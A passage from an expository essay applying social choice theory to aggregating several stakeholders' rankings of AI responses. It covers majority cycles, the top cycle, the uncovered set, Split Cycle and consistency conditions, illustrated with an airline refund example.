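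McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) dropped the assumption about distances and required only that each person's preferences vary continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide over any small region. Almost any two options then belong to the same cycle, unless the boundary of the set of cycling options meets very restrictive conditions. McKelvey concluded that the transitive closure of the majority relation, which defines the top cycle, seemed useless as a social choice rule in models of interest to economists. He added that someone who sets the order of votes could generally produce nearly any outcome, "even Pareto dominated points".

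The four-response example already allows this kind of control. Suppose an assistant keeps one response at a time and replaces it whenever a majority prefers the next one. If the responses come in the order c, b, a, d, each replaces the one before it, and the passenger receives d.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) looked for limits on what an agenda setter can achieve. One is that each vote can move the outcome farther from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius, so if the yolk is small, reaching a distant option takes many votes. The proposals must also jump back and forth across the space, which participants might well notice. Miller also cites a theorem by Norman Schofield (1978), which implies that if the outcome could only change gradually, majority votes in two dimensions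 would essentially keep it among the undominated options.

The yolk tends to shrink as groups grow. In simulations that Miller reviews, the yolk for several hundred voters with random ideal points had about a quarter of the radius typical of small groups. A system with three or ten stakeholders would benefit little from this. And these limits concern sequences of votes, whereas the top cycle ignores the length of a chain, so a dominated option belongs to it whether it needs three steps to reach a good option or a thousand.

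Groups with an even number of members are exceptions to the theorem more often, because an option may tie with others and still be unbeaten. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, study groups of four or more with exactly one unbeaten option. They prove that a finite series of majority wins leads to that option from any starting point. The Schwartz set, which is based only on outright wins, therefore contains that option alone.

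The top cycle does worse. With four stakeholders at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the centre (0, 0) is unbeaten, so the top cycle includes it. The top cycle also includes (1.5, 0), which lies outside the square, because it ties with the centre by two votes to two. But all four stakeholders prefer (1, 0) to (1.5, 0).

Raising the threshold for a win doesn't help either. Miller reports a theorem of Joseph Greenberg (1979) that a two-dimensional space always has an unbeaten option if a win requires more than two-thirds of the votes. But a choice function that satisfies β+ must still treat every pair in which neither option meets the threshold as a tie, so choosing an unbeaten option can require choosing dominated ones too.

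### Rankings along a single line

Cycles disappear if the stakeholders disagree about only one thing, so that their rankings are single-peaked. This means that the responses can be arranged along a line so that each stakeholder, comparing two responses on the same side of their favourite, prefers the nearer one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of stakeholders, the median stakeholder's favourite then beats every other response. The top cycle therefore selects only that response, which cannot be dominated because it beats all the others.

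The refund rankings are not single-peaked. If they were, the responses could be placed on a line so that, of any three, nobody ranked the middle one last. But among a, b and c, the developer ranks c last, the airline ranks a last, and the passenger ranks b last, so none of these responses can go in the middle.

A small change removes the cycle. Suppose the passenger would rather accept another flight than write to the regulator, so that she ranks the responses c, d, b, a. All three rankings are now single-peaked when the responses are ordered a, b, c, d. The favourites are a, b and c, and the median favourite, b, beats every other response. The top cycle therefore excludes d, although nobody has changed how they rank c against d.

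The condition that the number of stakeholders be odd is essential. With only the developer, who ranks the responses a, c, d, and the airline, which ranks them c, d, a, the rankings are single-peaked in the order a, c, d, but the top cycle still selects d. Single-peaked rankings make majority wins transitive, but not ties, and d is connected to c in that example because d ties with a and a ties with c.

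How much single-peaked rankings help therefore depends on what the stakeholders disagree about. Some disputes over AI responses might fit well on a single scale from cautious to permissive. If the stakeholders also disagree about who should bear a burden, the options differ in two ways, and cycles can return.

### Assigning objects to people

Restricting preferences doesn't always help. One example is the allocation of objects among people, such as an airline assigning five seats on a replacement flight to five passengers who each care only about their own seat. An assignment is Pareto-optimal if any change that benefits someone also harms someone else. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* proves that the top cycle always contains every Pareto-optimal assignment. This isn't true of rankings in general. From {a, c, d} in the refund case, the top cycle selects only c, although a is undominated because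 the developer ranks it first.

The proof uses the known fact that an assignment is Pareto-optimal exactly when it can result from letting people pick in some order. Suppose the last person in the order moves to an earlier place. Everyone else then has the same seats to choose from or fewer, so nobody else gains. If the assignment changes, at least one other person loses, so the old assignment beats or ties with the new one. Repeating the move can turn any picking order into any other, so a chain of such wins or ties leads from any Pareto-optimal assignment to any other. An airline that lets passengers pick in turn will therefore reach a Pareto-optimal assignment in the top cycle.

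But the top cycle usually contains dominated assignments too. With five or more people, it avoids them in only three situations. The first is when everybody has the same ranking, so no assignment is dominated. The second is when everybody has a different favourite. The third is when exactly two people share a favourite, those two also share a second choice, and that second choice is nobody else's favourite. In all other cases, the top cycle contains every assignment that Pareto-dominates at least one other, including those that are themselves dominated.

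*Majoritarian Assignment Rules* gives an example in which many of seven people receive their least preferred object. A chain of majority comparisons still leads from this assignment to a Pareto-optimal one. The chain works by giving a few people slightly worse objects, which frees better objects for others who gain much more.

These results use the weaker kind of domination, in which some people may keep the same object. But the theorem also covers assignments that everyone would like to change, as the following rankings of seats A to E show.

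| Passenger | Ranking | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D, E, B | A | B |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, D, E, B | C | D |
| 4 | D, A, C, E, B | D | E |
| 5 | E, B, C, D, A | E | A |

Passengers 1 and 2 share a favourite but have different second choices, so none of the three favourable situations applies. Three passengers also rank seat B last so, by the theorem, the top cycle contains all 120 possible assignments. It therefore includes the second assignment, although all five passengers prefer the first.

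## How often dominated responses are selected

Brandt and Lederer expect the top cycle to rarely select dominated responses, because the members of a large group almost never all rank two candidates the same way. Most real elections also have a Condorcet winner, which the top cycle selects alone. Either condition is enough to prevent the rule from selecting a dominated candidate. But both are facts about elections, which have many voters and few candidates, whereas an AI system might have three stakeholders and a hundred candidate responses.

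### Majority winners in elections

For the claim about Condorcet winners, Brandt and Lederer cite four studies published between 2006 and 2016, including one by Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig. Seedig's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, draws on his research with Brandt and reports that the top cycle very rarely has more than three members in real-world data. This matters for the defence because, with an odd number of voters and no tied rankings, a top cycle can include a dominated candidate only if it has at least four members.

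*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) provides newer evidence from 253 elections in 59 countries. Barbaro and Kurella used national surveys, averaging about 1,730 respondents each, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared the parties or candidates in pairs. A majority cycle prevented there being a winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections (Peru in 2011). That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

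They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those that could not affect who won. Only five of the 8,099 sets formed a cycle. If all rankings had been equally likely in these large electorates, about 8.8% of the sets, or roughly 700, would have formed one.

This seems to happen because voters broadly agree on how the parties line up from left to right and tend to give lower ratings to parties farther from their own position, so few people rank the middle party of any three last. The agreement is only approximate, and adequately describing the ratings took two or three dimensions in most of these elections. These results are compatible with McKelvey's theorem, which is about every point in a space rather than a handful of parties.

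Large electorates also make narrow majorities more stable than they look. In the Dutch survey from 2017, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But the only strict ranking that helps reverse both is GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 third, and only about 50 of the 938 respondents held it. In a group of three, one person can change the result, as the passenger did when she changed her mind about rebooking.

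Other election evidence is less favourable. Barbaro and Kurella mention a study by Desai and Kalandrakis (2025) of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that most had no party that beat every other, although every election had a party that no other beat. An unbeaten party that ties with others does not guarantee a small top cycle, because the rule counts ties as links. Even so, the top cycle would hardly ever contain a dominated party, because unanimity is very unlikely in a national electorate.

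### Three stakeholders and four responses

For small groups, we can count the cases directly. If three stakeholders rank four responses independently, and each of the 24 possible rankings is equally likely, there are 24³ = 13,824 equally likely profiles, where a profile is one ranking per stakeholder. The top cycle contains a dominated response in 144 of them, or one in 96.

Every such case has the same majority winners as the refund case once the responses are relabelled. Everyone ranks c above d, while majorities rank d above a, a above b, and b above c. A stakeholder who agreed with all three majorities would rank d above c, so each agrees with at most two, which makes at most six agreements among the three stakeholders. Each majority contains at least two people, so there are also at least six agreements. Therefore each stakeholder agrees with exactly two majorities, and each majority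 has exactly one dissenter.

Knowing where someone dissents is enough to fix their whole ranking:

- Whoever ranks a above d, against the majority, must have the ranking abcd.
- Whoever ranks b above a must have bcda.
- Whoever ranks c above b must have cdab.

These are the refund rankings. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the responses and six ways to distribute the three rankings among the stakeholders, which gives 24 × 6 = 144 combinations.

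The defence holds up fairly well so far. Eight-ninths of the 13,824 profiles have a Condorcet winner, and only about 9% of the remaining 1,536 have a dominated response among those tied. If a lottery with equal odds breaks the tie, the passenger receives the dominated response in one case in 384. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the system chooses. Over a million such prompts, it would happen about 2,600 times.

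### Two stakeholders

With only two stakeholders, the defence fails even on short menus. Suppose the developer ranks three responses a, b, c. The top cycle contains a dominated response if the airline ranks them b, c, a or c, a, b, and not otherwise. The same is true, with different labels, for each of the developer's six possible rankings, so the top cycle contains a dominated response in 12 of the 36 profiles.

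The top cycle includes dominated responses more often when menus are longer. With two stakeholders, the top cycle is the smallest group of responses that both rank above all the rest. It contains no dominated response only if it has one member or the two stakeholders rank its members in exactly opposite orders. If the developer's ranking of n responses is fixed, a top cycle of k responses meets this condition in (n − k)! of the airline's possible rankings, since the airline can put the remaining responses in any order. The total number of airline rankings that keep dominated responses out of the top cycle is therefore 0! + 1! + … + (n − 1)!.

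| Responses on the menu | Possible rankings for the airline | Rankings that bring in a dominated response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| 5 | 120 | 86 | 72% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,219,686 | 89% |

These figures depend on counting ties as links. The Schwartz set counts only outright wins, and with two stakeholders an outright win requires both votes, so the set contains exactly the undominated responses.

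### Larger groups and longer menus

If n people rank responses at random, they all agree on the order of a given pair with probability 2^(1−n). That is one in four for three people, one in 512 for ten, and about one in 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. A developer who collects rankings from hundreds of annotators will therefore hardly ever find a dominated response by chance, and the defence fits this setting best. Two or three institutions with a stake in a deployed assistant are much more likely to agree on a pair.

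The length of the menu also matters. A menu of 100 responses contains 4,950 pairs, so even ten stakeholders would all agree on about ten of them on average. With three stakeholders, most of the menu is dominated. The response in place k of the developer's ranking is undominated if no response above it is also preferred to it by both other stakeholders. The chance of this is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k. Adding these chances for all 100 places gives an average of about 14 undominated responses, which leaves about 86 dominated.

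Condorcet winners become less common as the menu grows. If three stakeholders would rank fractions u, v and w of possible responses above a given response, another response beats it with probability q = uv + uw + vw − 2uvw. The chance that a menu of n responses has a Condorcet winner is n times the average of (1 − q)^(n−1) over all values of u, v and w between 0 and 1. This is 8/9 for four responses, about two-thirds for ten and about a quarter for 100.

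*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves general results of this kind in a model where a fixed number of people, at least three, rank n responses. As n grows, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three people and 1/n for any even number of people.

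A menu can contain a cycle without having a dominated response in the top cycle, since a Condorcet winner may beat everything in the cycle. But Liu and colleagues also expect, though they have not proved, that the probability of the top cycle containing every response approaches one as the menu grows. If they are right, the top cycle will almost always contain dominated responses when three stakeholders have random rankings and the menu is long enough.

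### How far real rankings differ from random ones

Assuming that all rankings are equally likely provides a useful benchmark because it favours no response and allows exact counts, but it is not a realistic description of what people want. Barbaro and Kurella tested whether each party or candidate was equally likely to appear at every place in respondents' rankings, and rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429.

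The rate can be higher or lower when rankings are not random. If three stakeholders' rankings are single-peaked, it falls from one in 96 to zero. It rises if d is a slightly defective copy of c, so that everyone ranks d directly below c, and the rankings are otherwise random. The top cycle then selects d whenever a, b and c form a cycle. This happens in one in 18 profiles (12 of 216), more than five times the benchmark rate. For two stakeholders choosing among a, c and d, such a copy raises the rate from one in three to one in two, because they disagree about a and c half the time.

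This second departure is a concern because language models often produce such variants. Stakeholders often agree unanimously when one variant is clearly worse, and a disagreement over the remaining options is then enough to create a cycle.

Shared views about quality should make cycles less common, but perhaps not by much. Liu and colleagues also consider a model in which each response has a weight, and people build their rankings from the top down, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight. Their results still hold if all the weights stay within fixed bounds, and even if a small enough minority have arbitrary rankings. But these results are for very long menus, and a strong favourite could survive on shorter ones. Their simulations used menus of up to 400 responses and gave the favoured response only a slight advantage, at most about 1.65 times the weight of any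 other.

*Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) simulates majority comparisons in which the alternatives have a true order and the worse of any two wins with probability p. With n alternatives, the top cycle usually excluded at least one when p was as low as 1/n², which is 1 in 400 for a menu of 20. If p were 1 in 20, the best response would lose at least one of its 19 comparisons 62% of the time. There would then be no Condorcet winner unless another response beat all the rest.

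In large annotator pools, occasional mistakes can also hide the fact that a response is dominated. Suppose 100 annotators all think d is worse than c, but each independently has a 1% chance of marking the pair incorrectly. The recorded preference will be unanimous only 37% of the time. In the other cases d no longer counts as dominated, although it is as bad as before. The rarity that Brandt and Lederer rely on therefore comes partly from requiring unanimity, and a rule can avoid dominated responses while still selecting ones that almost everyone considers worse than an available alternative.

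### Evidence of cycles in judgements of AI responses

Liu and colleagues study hypothetical people who rank responses according to a probability model, so their results cannot show how often actual annotators produce cycles. They also rely on a simulation for their estimate that, with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings give a cycle. As real-world evidence of cycles, they cite Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 study of Danish elections. They caution that annotators typically rank only a few responses, whereas the theorems describe what happens with many.

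Measuring how often dominated responses are selected would require several people to rank the same responses to the same prompt, with at least four responses if the number of people is odd. If each person compares only one pair, researchers can detect a majority cycle when enough people judge each pair, but they cannot tell whether everyone who preferred d to a also preferred c to d.

Cycles do appear when the "voters" are measures of performance instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses results from MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge in 57 subjects. It treats six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters and the language models as candidates. In 51 of the 57 subjects, some three measures produced a majority cycle among some three models. This criterion is much easier to meet than the election study's, because a subject counted if any of the 20 possible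 groups of three measures produced a single cycle. Random rankings would produce a cycle for one in 18 combinations of three voters and three candidates, so a search through many combinations would probably find one.

The result is still relevant to systems that weigh a few separate criteria. Accuracy, speed and brevity can conflict much as the developer, the airline and the passenger do, and there is no reason to expect them to line up along a single scale the way political parties tend to. But the result doesn't show how often people disagree in this way over AI responses.

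An AI judge, a model that compares other models' responses, might prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a when it compares them two at a time. That cycle would come from one inconsistent judge, not from disagreement between stakeholders. A model trained to predict human preferences could also show a cycle that the people themselves do not have. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that such a model gives only a noisy estimate of what people prefer. When the true majority is narrow, a small error can reverse the predicted winner of a pair and create a cycle. Before treating a cycle in automated judgements as evidence of conflict between stakeholders, one would have to recover each stakeholder's own ranking and check that the cycle remains.

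## Rules that satisfy expansion consistency and exclude dominated responses

The Pareto rule, as economists call it, selects every undominated response on the menu. It is the simplest rule that satisfies γ (expansion consistency) and never selects a dominated response. If nothing in menu A or menu B dominates x, then nothing in the combined menu does either, so γ holds. In the refund case, the Pareto rule selects a, b and c.

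The Pareto rule also satisfies α (contraction consistency), because removing candidates cannot turn an undominated response into a dominated one. But it settles very few disagreements. If 99 people out of 100 prefer one of two responses, it still selects both. The uncovered set and Split Cycle also satisfy γ and exclude dominated responses, but they are more decisive. When there are only two responses, both rules follow the majority. In the refund case, they too select a, b and c.

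### Why these rules agree in the refund case

A rule is symmetric if it treats all stakeholders alike, treats all responses alike, and considers only how stakeholders rank the responses on the menu. The rankings of {a, b, c} are abc, bca and cab. Replacing a with b, b with c, and c with a produces the same three rankings, so a symmetric rule that selects any of these responses must select all three. The same is true of {a, b, d}, where the rankings are abd, bda and dab.

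A symmetric rule therefore selects a and b from both of these menus. Their union is the full menu, so γ requires the rule to select a and b there too. The rule also selects c from {a, b, c} and, under the Pareto condition, from {c, d}, so γ requires it to select c from the full menu as well. The Pareto condition excludes d. Every symmetric rule that satisfies both conditions must therefore select exactly a, b and c from the full menu.

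This argument also shows that some rules, such as Borda's, violate γ. Borda's rule gives each response points according to its place in each ranking. With three points for first place and none for last, c scores 6, b scores 5, a scores 4 and d scores 3, so the rule selects only c. On each of the two smaller menus, a and b tie with the third response, so the rule selects all three, but it selects neither a nor b from the full menu.

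### Repairing a rule that violates γ

One can repair Borda's rule by letting it select more responses as tied winners. Brandt and Dong define the γ-hull of a rule as its smallest enlargement that satisfies γ. The γ-hull selects y from a menu if, for every other response x on it, the original rule selects y from some part of the menu that contains both x and y. The γ-hull of Borda's rule selects a, b and c in the refund case.

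The γ-hull never adds a dominated response if the original rule satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers x to y, the original rule never selects y from a menu containing x, so y fails the γ-hull's test. Any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition can therefore be extended to satisfy γ as well, but with more ties.

Brandt and Dong observe that the Pareto rule, which selects all undominated responses, is the γ-hull of a simpler rule that selects every response someone ranks first. Suppose two stakeholders have the rankings abc and cba. The simpler rule selects b from {a, b} and from {b, c}, but not from {a, b, c}, where b is everyone's second choice. Under γ, it would have to select b there too. For any undominated response and any alternative, at least one person prefers the undominated response. The simpler rule therefore selects the undominated response from every pair that contains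 it, so γ requires selecting it from the whole menu.

### Preferences that depend on the menu

By Tyson's theorem, a rule satisfies γ if and only if it is what Brandt and Dong call locally rationalisable. Such a rule selects the best responses in each menu according to strict preferences that contain no cycles. The preferences may vary with the menu, but if one response is preferred to another, it must still be preferred when other responses are removed from the menu.

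Local rationalisability implies γ. Suppose a rule selects x from A and from B but not from the combined menu. Then some y is strictly preferred to x on the combined menu. This y belongs to A or B, and the preference persists when the menu shrinks to whichever of the two contains y, so the rule could not have selected x from that menu.

For the converse, one has to construct the relations. Say that x is strictly preferred to y on a menu if the rule never selects y from any part of that menu containing x. These preferences have the required properties:

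- They persist on smaller menus, which have fewer parts to check.
- They cannot form a cycle, because the rule would then be unable to select anything from a menu made up of the responses in the cycle.
- If nothing is strictly preferred to y, the rule selects y from several smaller menus that together make up the whole one, so γ requires it to select y there.
- If the rule selects y from the menu, then by definition nothing on it is strictly preferred to y.

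When everyone prefers c to d, the Pareto condition forbids selecting d from any menu that contains c. A rule that satisfies γ meets this condition exactly when, under the relation just defined, every unanimous preference remains strict on all menus containing both responses. Under the top cycle, c is strictly preferred to d on {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} but not on the full menu.

### Deleting majority wins

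For rules based on majority votes, Brandt and Dong describe the construction as a graph. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each majority comparison, delete arrows until no cycle remains, and select the responses that no arrow points to. The top cycle, the uncovered set and Split Cycle all work this way and differ only in which arrows they delete. (So does two-stage majoritarian choice, which also uses a fixed order of the responses.)

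To satisfy γ, a rule that deletes a win on one menu must also delete it on every larger menu. A rule does this if the wins it deletes from a cycle depend only on the responses in that cycle. Ranked pairs, a voting method, also breaks cycles but violates γ. It goes through the wins from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with wins it has already accepted. Adding a response can make it skip a strong win, which may let it accept a weaker one that it skipped on the smaller menu. Brandt and Dong report that Kemeny's and Schulze's methods violate γ for a similar reason.

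A rule that never deletes a unanimous win satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers c to d, the arrow from c to d remains, so the rule cannot select d.

### The uncovered set

One response covers another if it beats the other and also beats everything the other beats. The uncovered set consists of the responses that no other response covers. In the refund case, d beats only a. Since c beats both a and d, c covers d. None of the other three is covered:

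- Only c and d beat a, but a beats b and neither of them does.
- Only a beats b, but b beats c and a does not.
- Only b beats c, but c beats a and b does not.

*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) illustrates covering with the same pattern of majorities under different labels. It shows that covering gives a transitive collective preference that respects unanimity, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, and gives nobody a veto. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because the theorem also assumes that the collective preference between two options depends only on how people rank those two. Covering does not meet that condition, since whether c covers d also depends on a.

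If everyone prefers response x to response y, then x covers y, and the uncovered set excludes y. Since everyone prefers x to y, x beats y. If y also beats some z, everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, because they rank x above y. So x beats z by at least as large a margin as y does.

The uncovered set also satisfies γ. If x covers y on a menu, x still covers y when other responses are removed, since there are fewer comparisons to check. The set is never empty, because covering is transitive and so cannot form a cycle.

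Excluding every covered response may seem stricter than necessary. Suppose the developer ranks the responses dabc, the airline bcda and the passenger cabd. Every pair has the same winner as in the refund case, although every vote is now 2–1. The uncovered set again excludes d, even though d is now the developer's favourite and no response dominates it.

A rule that depends only on which response wins each pair must select the same responses under these rankings as under the original ones, so if it excludes d in one case, it must exclude d in the other. *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (2015) generalizes this by proving that every majority pattern is compatible with some set of rankings in which all the covered responses are dominated. A rule that applies to any number of stakeholders, depends only on pairwise winners, and satisfies the Pareto condition can therefore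 select only uncovered responses.

*Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* attributes a result in the other direction to Hervé Moulin (1986). It applies when there are no majority ties and the rule depends only on which response wins each pair. If such a rule satisfies γ, treats responses alike and selects only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, it must select every response in the uncovered set. Together, the two results imply that the uncovered set is the only rule of this kind that also satisfies the Pareto condition. Any other rule with these properties must use more information than who wins each pair.

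### How long a chain can be

When no pair is tied, the uncovered set can also be defined as the set of responses that reach every other response through a chain of at most two majority wins. A dominated response needs at least three wins to reach the response that dominates it, so it is always excluded. The top cycle allows chains of any length, which is why it selects d.

Allowing one more step brings d back. *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) describes the uncaptured set, which allows chains of three steps when there are no ties. In the refund case, d beats a, a beats b, and b beats c, so d reaches c in three steps. It reaches a and b in fewer, so the uncaptured set includes all four responses.

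The untrapped set, also proposed by Duggan, allows chains of any length but counts only outright wins as links. Since no pair is tied in the refund case, it also selects every response. Equivalently, a response is in the untrapped set if it is unbeaten after some set of wins is deleted to break all the cycles, where restoring any deleted win would create a cycle again. In the refund case, one could keep the wins of d over a, a over b, and b over c, and delete the other three. This leaves d unbeaten but deletes the only unanimous win, which the definition permits because it ignores the size of a win.

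### Split Cycle

Split Cycle takes account of the size of each win. As Holliday and Pacuit describe it in *Split Cycle*, the rule first identifies the win or wins with the smallest margin in each cycle. After every cycle has been checked, it discards all of these wins and selects the responses that remain undefeated. Every cycle loses its weakest win, so no cycle remains and at least one response is always undefeated.

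The refund case has three cycles, and the smallest margin in each is 1.

| Cycle | Margins, in order | Wins discarded |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | 1, 1, 1 | all three |
| a beats b, b beats d, d beats a | 1, 1, 1 | all three |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats a | 1, 1, 3, 1 | all except c over d |

Only the win of c over d remains, so the rule selects a, b and c.

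Split Cycle satisfies the Pareto condition because it never discards a unanimous win. With n stakeholders, a unanimous win has margin n, the largest possible, so it could have the smallest margin in a cycle only if every win in the cycle were unanimous. Each stakeholder would then rank the first response above the second, the second above the third, and so on until the last was above the first, which no consistent ranking can do. Split Cycle also satisfies γ because a cycle on one menu is also a cycle on every larger menu, so if the rule discards a win on the smaller menu, it also discards that win on the larger one.

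The same reasoning extends to nearly unanimous wins. No stakeholder can agree with all k wins in a cycle, so the average win has the support of at most (k − 1)/k of the stakeholders, and the weakest win has no more than the average. A cycle on a menu of m responses has at most m wins, so Split Cycle keeps every win with more than (m − 1)/m of the votes (three-quarters on a menu of four). If stakeholders outnumber responses, the rule therefore excludes any response that all but one of them rank below the same other response.

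The uncovered set offers no such protection. Suppose 100 annotators rank a, c and d as follows.

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | c, d, a |
| 49 | a, c, d |
| 2 | d, a, c |

Here 98 annotators prefer c to d, 51 prefer d to a, and 51 prefer a to c. These wins form a cycle, so the uncovered set selects all three responses. Split Cycle discards the two narrow wins, keeps the win of c over d, and selects only a and c. Excluding responses like d is a considerable advantage in a large pool, where a single mistaken judgement can stop a response from counting as dominated.

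But Split Cycle does not always select fewer responses than the uncovered set. With the rankings dabc, bcda and cabd, every margin is 1 and every win lies on a cycle, so Split Cycle discards every win and selects all four responses. The uncovered set excludes d. Split Cycle's selection seems easier to defend here, since the majority for c over d is no larger than any majority in the chain from d to c.

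### Majority ties and variants of the uncovered set

The definition of covering is ambiguous when two responses tie. For example, in the earlier case where only the developer and the airline choose from {a, c, d}, c beats d by two votes to none, and a ties with both.

Theorists have proposed several ways to define covering when there are ties. All of them require x to beat y, but they differ in what else they require:

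- Bordes covering requires x to beat everything that y beats.
- Gillies covering requires everything that beats x to beat y as well.
- McKelvey covering requires both.
- Deep covering, which Duggan introduced, requires everything that beats or ties with x to beat y.

The earlier proof that a unanimously preferred response covers the one below it works for Bordes covering even with ties. It also works for Gillies covering, because if everyone prefers x to y, anyone who prefers some z to x must also prefer z to y. It therefore works for McKelvey covering too. Under all three definitions, c covers d, and the uncovered sets select only a and c.

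Deep covering is stricter. Response a ties with c, so c deeply covers d only if a beats d. But a only ties with d, so the deep uncovered set includes d. Duggan gives a four-voter example with the same structure and proves that this structure cannot occur under majority rule with an odd number of voters. In a model of elections where parties compete for voters who vote strategically, the deep uncovered set is the only one of these sets that always contains every platform the parties might choose in equilibrium.

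In a two-step chain, the Bordes version requires the first step to be a win, and the Gillies version requires the second step to be a win. The McKelvey version requires at least one win, at either step, while the deep version allows both steps to be ties. Response d can reach c in two steps only through a, and both steps are ties. To exclude dominated responses, a rule must therefore limit chains to two steps and require at least one outright win in every two-step chain.

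The choice among the other three versions can still affect the result. Duggan gives a six-response example in which the Gillies and Bordes versions share no responses. The McKelvey version always contains both. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* compares the three versions on problems of assigning objects to people. The Bordes and McKelvey versions are almost indistinguishable there, and the Gillies version selects the fewest assignments on average.

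A similar problem arises when individual stakeholders are indifferent. Suppose one person prefers x to y and all the others are indifferent. If x needs votes from more than half of all stakeholders to win, it cannot beat y. As Duggan points out, y then remains in all four versions of the uncovered set, even though one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. Majority margins avoid this because they compare only the votes for each side, so x wins by one vote to zero.

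The following table compares the rules in the original refund case and in the case with only two stakeholders.

| Rule | Majority wins it deletes | Three stakeholders, {a, b, c, d} | Two stakeholders, {a, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | all on any cycle, with ties as links | a, b, c, d | a, c, d |
| Untrapped set | all on cycles of outright wins | a, b, c, d | a, c |
| Uncaptured set | those on cycles of three or four, with limits on ties | a, b, c, d | a, c |
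| Deep uncovered set | those on cycles of three, with ties as links | a, b, c | a, c, d |
| Uncovered set (Gillies, Bordes or McKelvey) | those on cycles of three, with limits on ties | a, b, c | a, c |
| Split Cycle | those with the smallest margin in each cycle | a, b, c | a, c |
| Pareto rule | all except unanimous wins | a, b, c | a, c |

With two stakeholders, the untrapped and uncaptured sets exclude d because d has no outright win that could begin or end a chain to c. With three stakeholders, every step in the chain is an outright win, so both sets include d.

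### Which rules violate β+

Of the rules in the table, only the top cycle satisfies β+ (strong expansion consistency). In the refund case, Split Cycle, like the uncovered sets, violates it by selecting only d from {a, d} but a without d from the full menu. The Pareto rule also violates it, because it selects both a and d from {a, d} but a without d from the full menu.

The untrapped and uncaptured sets violate β+ when there are two stakeholders. Both select a and d from {a, d}, where the two are tied, but they select a and not d from {a, c, d}. Both rules also violate the Pareto condition on other menus, so a rule that violates β+ can still select dominated responses.

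Some of the rules come closer to β+ than others. A weaker requirement, the Aizerman condition, is that a rule must not select anything new when responses it did not select are removed from the menu. Dong motivates it with the same car-buyer example as β+. If all the buyer's choices from a long list also appear on a shorter one, the extra cars were of no interest and should not have affected the choice. For an AI system, the condition means that filtering out a losing response cannot turn another losing response into a winner.

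The uncovered sets, the uncaptured set and the Pareto rule satisfy the Aizerman condition, but Split Cycle does not. In an example that Holliday and Pacuit discuss in *Split Cycle*, two voters rank the options yxz, three rank them xzy, and four rank them zyx. The majorities are 6–3 for y over x, 7–2 for z over y, and 5–4 for x over z. Split Cycle discards the 5–4 majority and selects z alone. If y is removed, x beats z, and the rule selects x.

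Holliday and Pacuit accept this result. They argue that x has no claim to win while y is available, because a substantial majority prefers y to x. They think a rule should protect a winner only from newcomers that the winner beats, and γ already does that. This position is reasonable for elections, but for an assistant whose filters remove candidates late in the process, it means that removing an unselected response can change the reply.

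The condition γ+ requires that when two menus are merged, either all the responses selected from the first or all those selected from the second remain selected. It lies between the Aizerman condition and β+ in strength. A rule can satisfy γ+ and still exclude d in the refund case, but a different menu shows that no symmetric rule can always satisfy both γ+ and the Pareto condition.

Suppose the model generates a flawed copy of a, called e, and a flawed copy of b, called f, instead of d. Everyone ranks each copy directly below its original.

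| Stakeholder | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (developer) | a, e, b, f, c |
| 2 (airline) | b, f, c, a, e |
| 3 (passenger) | c, a, e, b, f |

Now suppose the responses arrive in two batches, {e, b, c} and {a, f, c}. The rankings within each batch form Condorcet's cycle, so a symmetric rule selects every response in both. When the batches merge, γ+ requires the rule to keep every response from at least one batch. It must therefore select e or f, although everyone prefers a to e and b to f.

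Symmetric rules can thus satisfy the Pareto condition together with γ and the Aizerman condition, as the uncovered set does, but they cannot satisfy both the Pareto condition and γ+. Brandt and Dong designed the alternating cycle to satisfy γ+. This rule selects the same responses as the top cycle when no pair is tied, so it also selects d in the refund case.

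## What it costs to exclude dominated responses

To keep the top cycle from selecting d, a designer could delete every dominated response from the menu and apply the top cycle to the rest. Bordes considered this rule, the filtered top cycle, in 1979. In the refund case it deletes d and selects a, b and c, the same responses that the uncovered set and Split Cycle select. Even though nobody wants the deleted responses, deleting them may change which of the others are selected, because it also removes their wins and losses.

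### Filtering before the top cycle

The filtered top cycle follows the majority on pairs and never selects a dominated response, so by Bordes's theorem it must violate β+ (strong expansion consistency). In the refund case, both it and the uncovered set violate β+ when the menu expands from {a, d} to the full menu.

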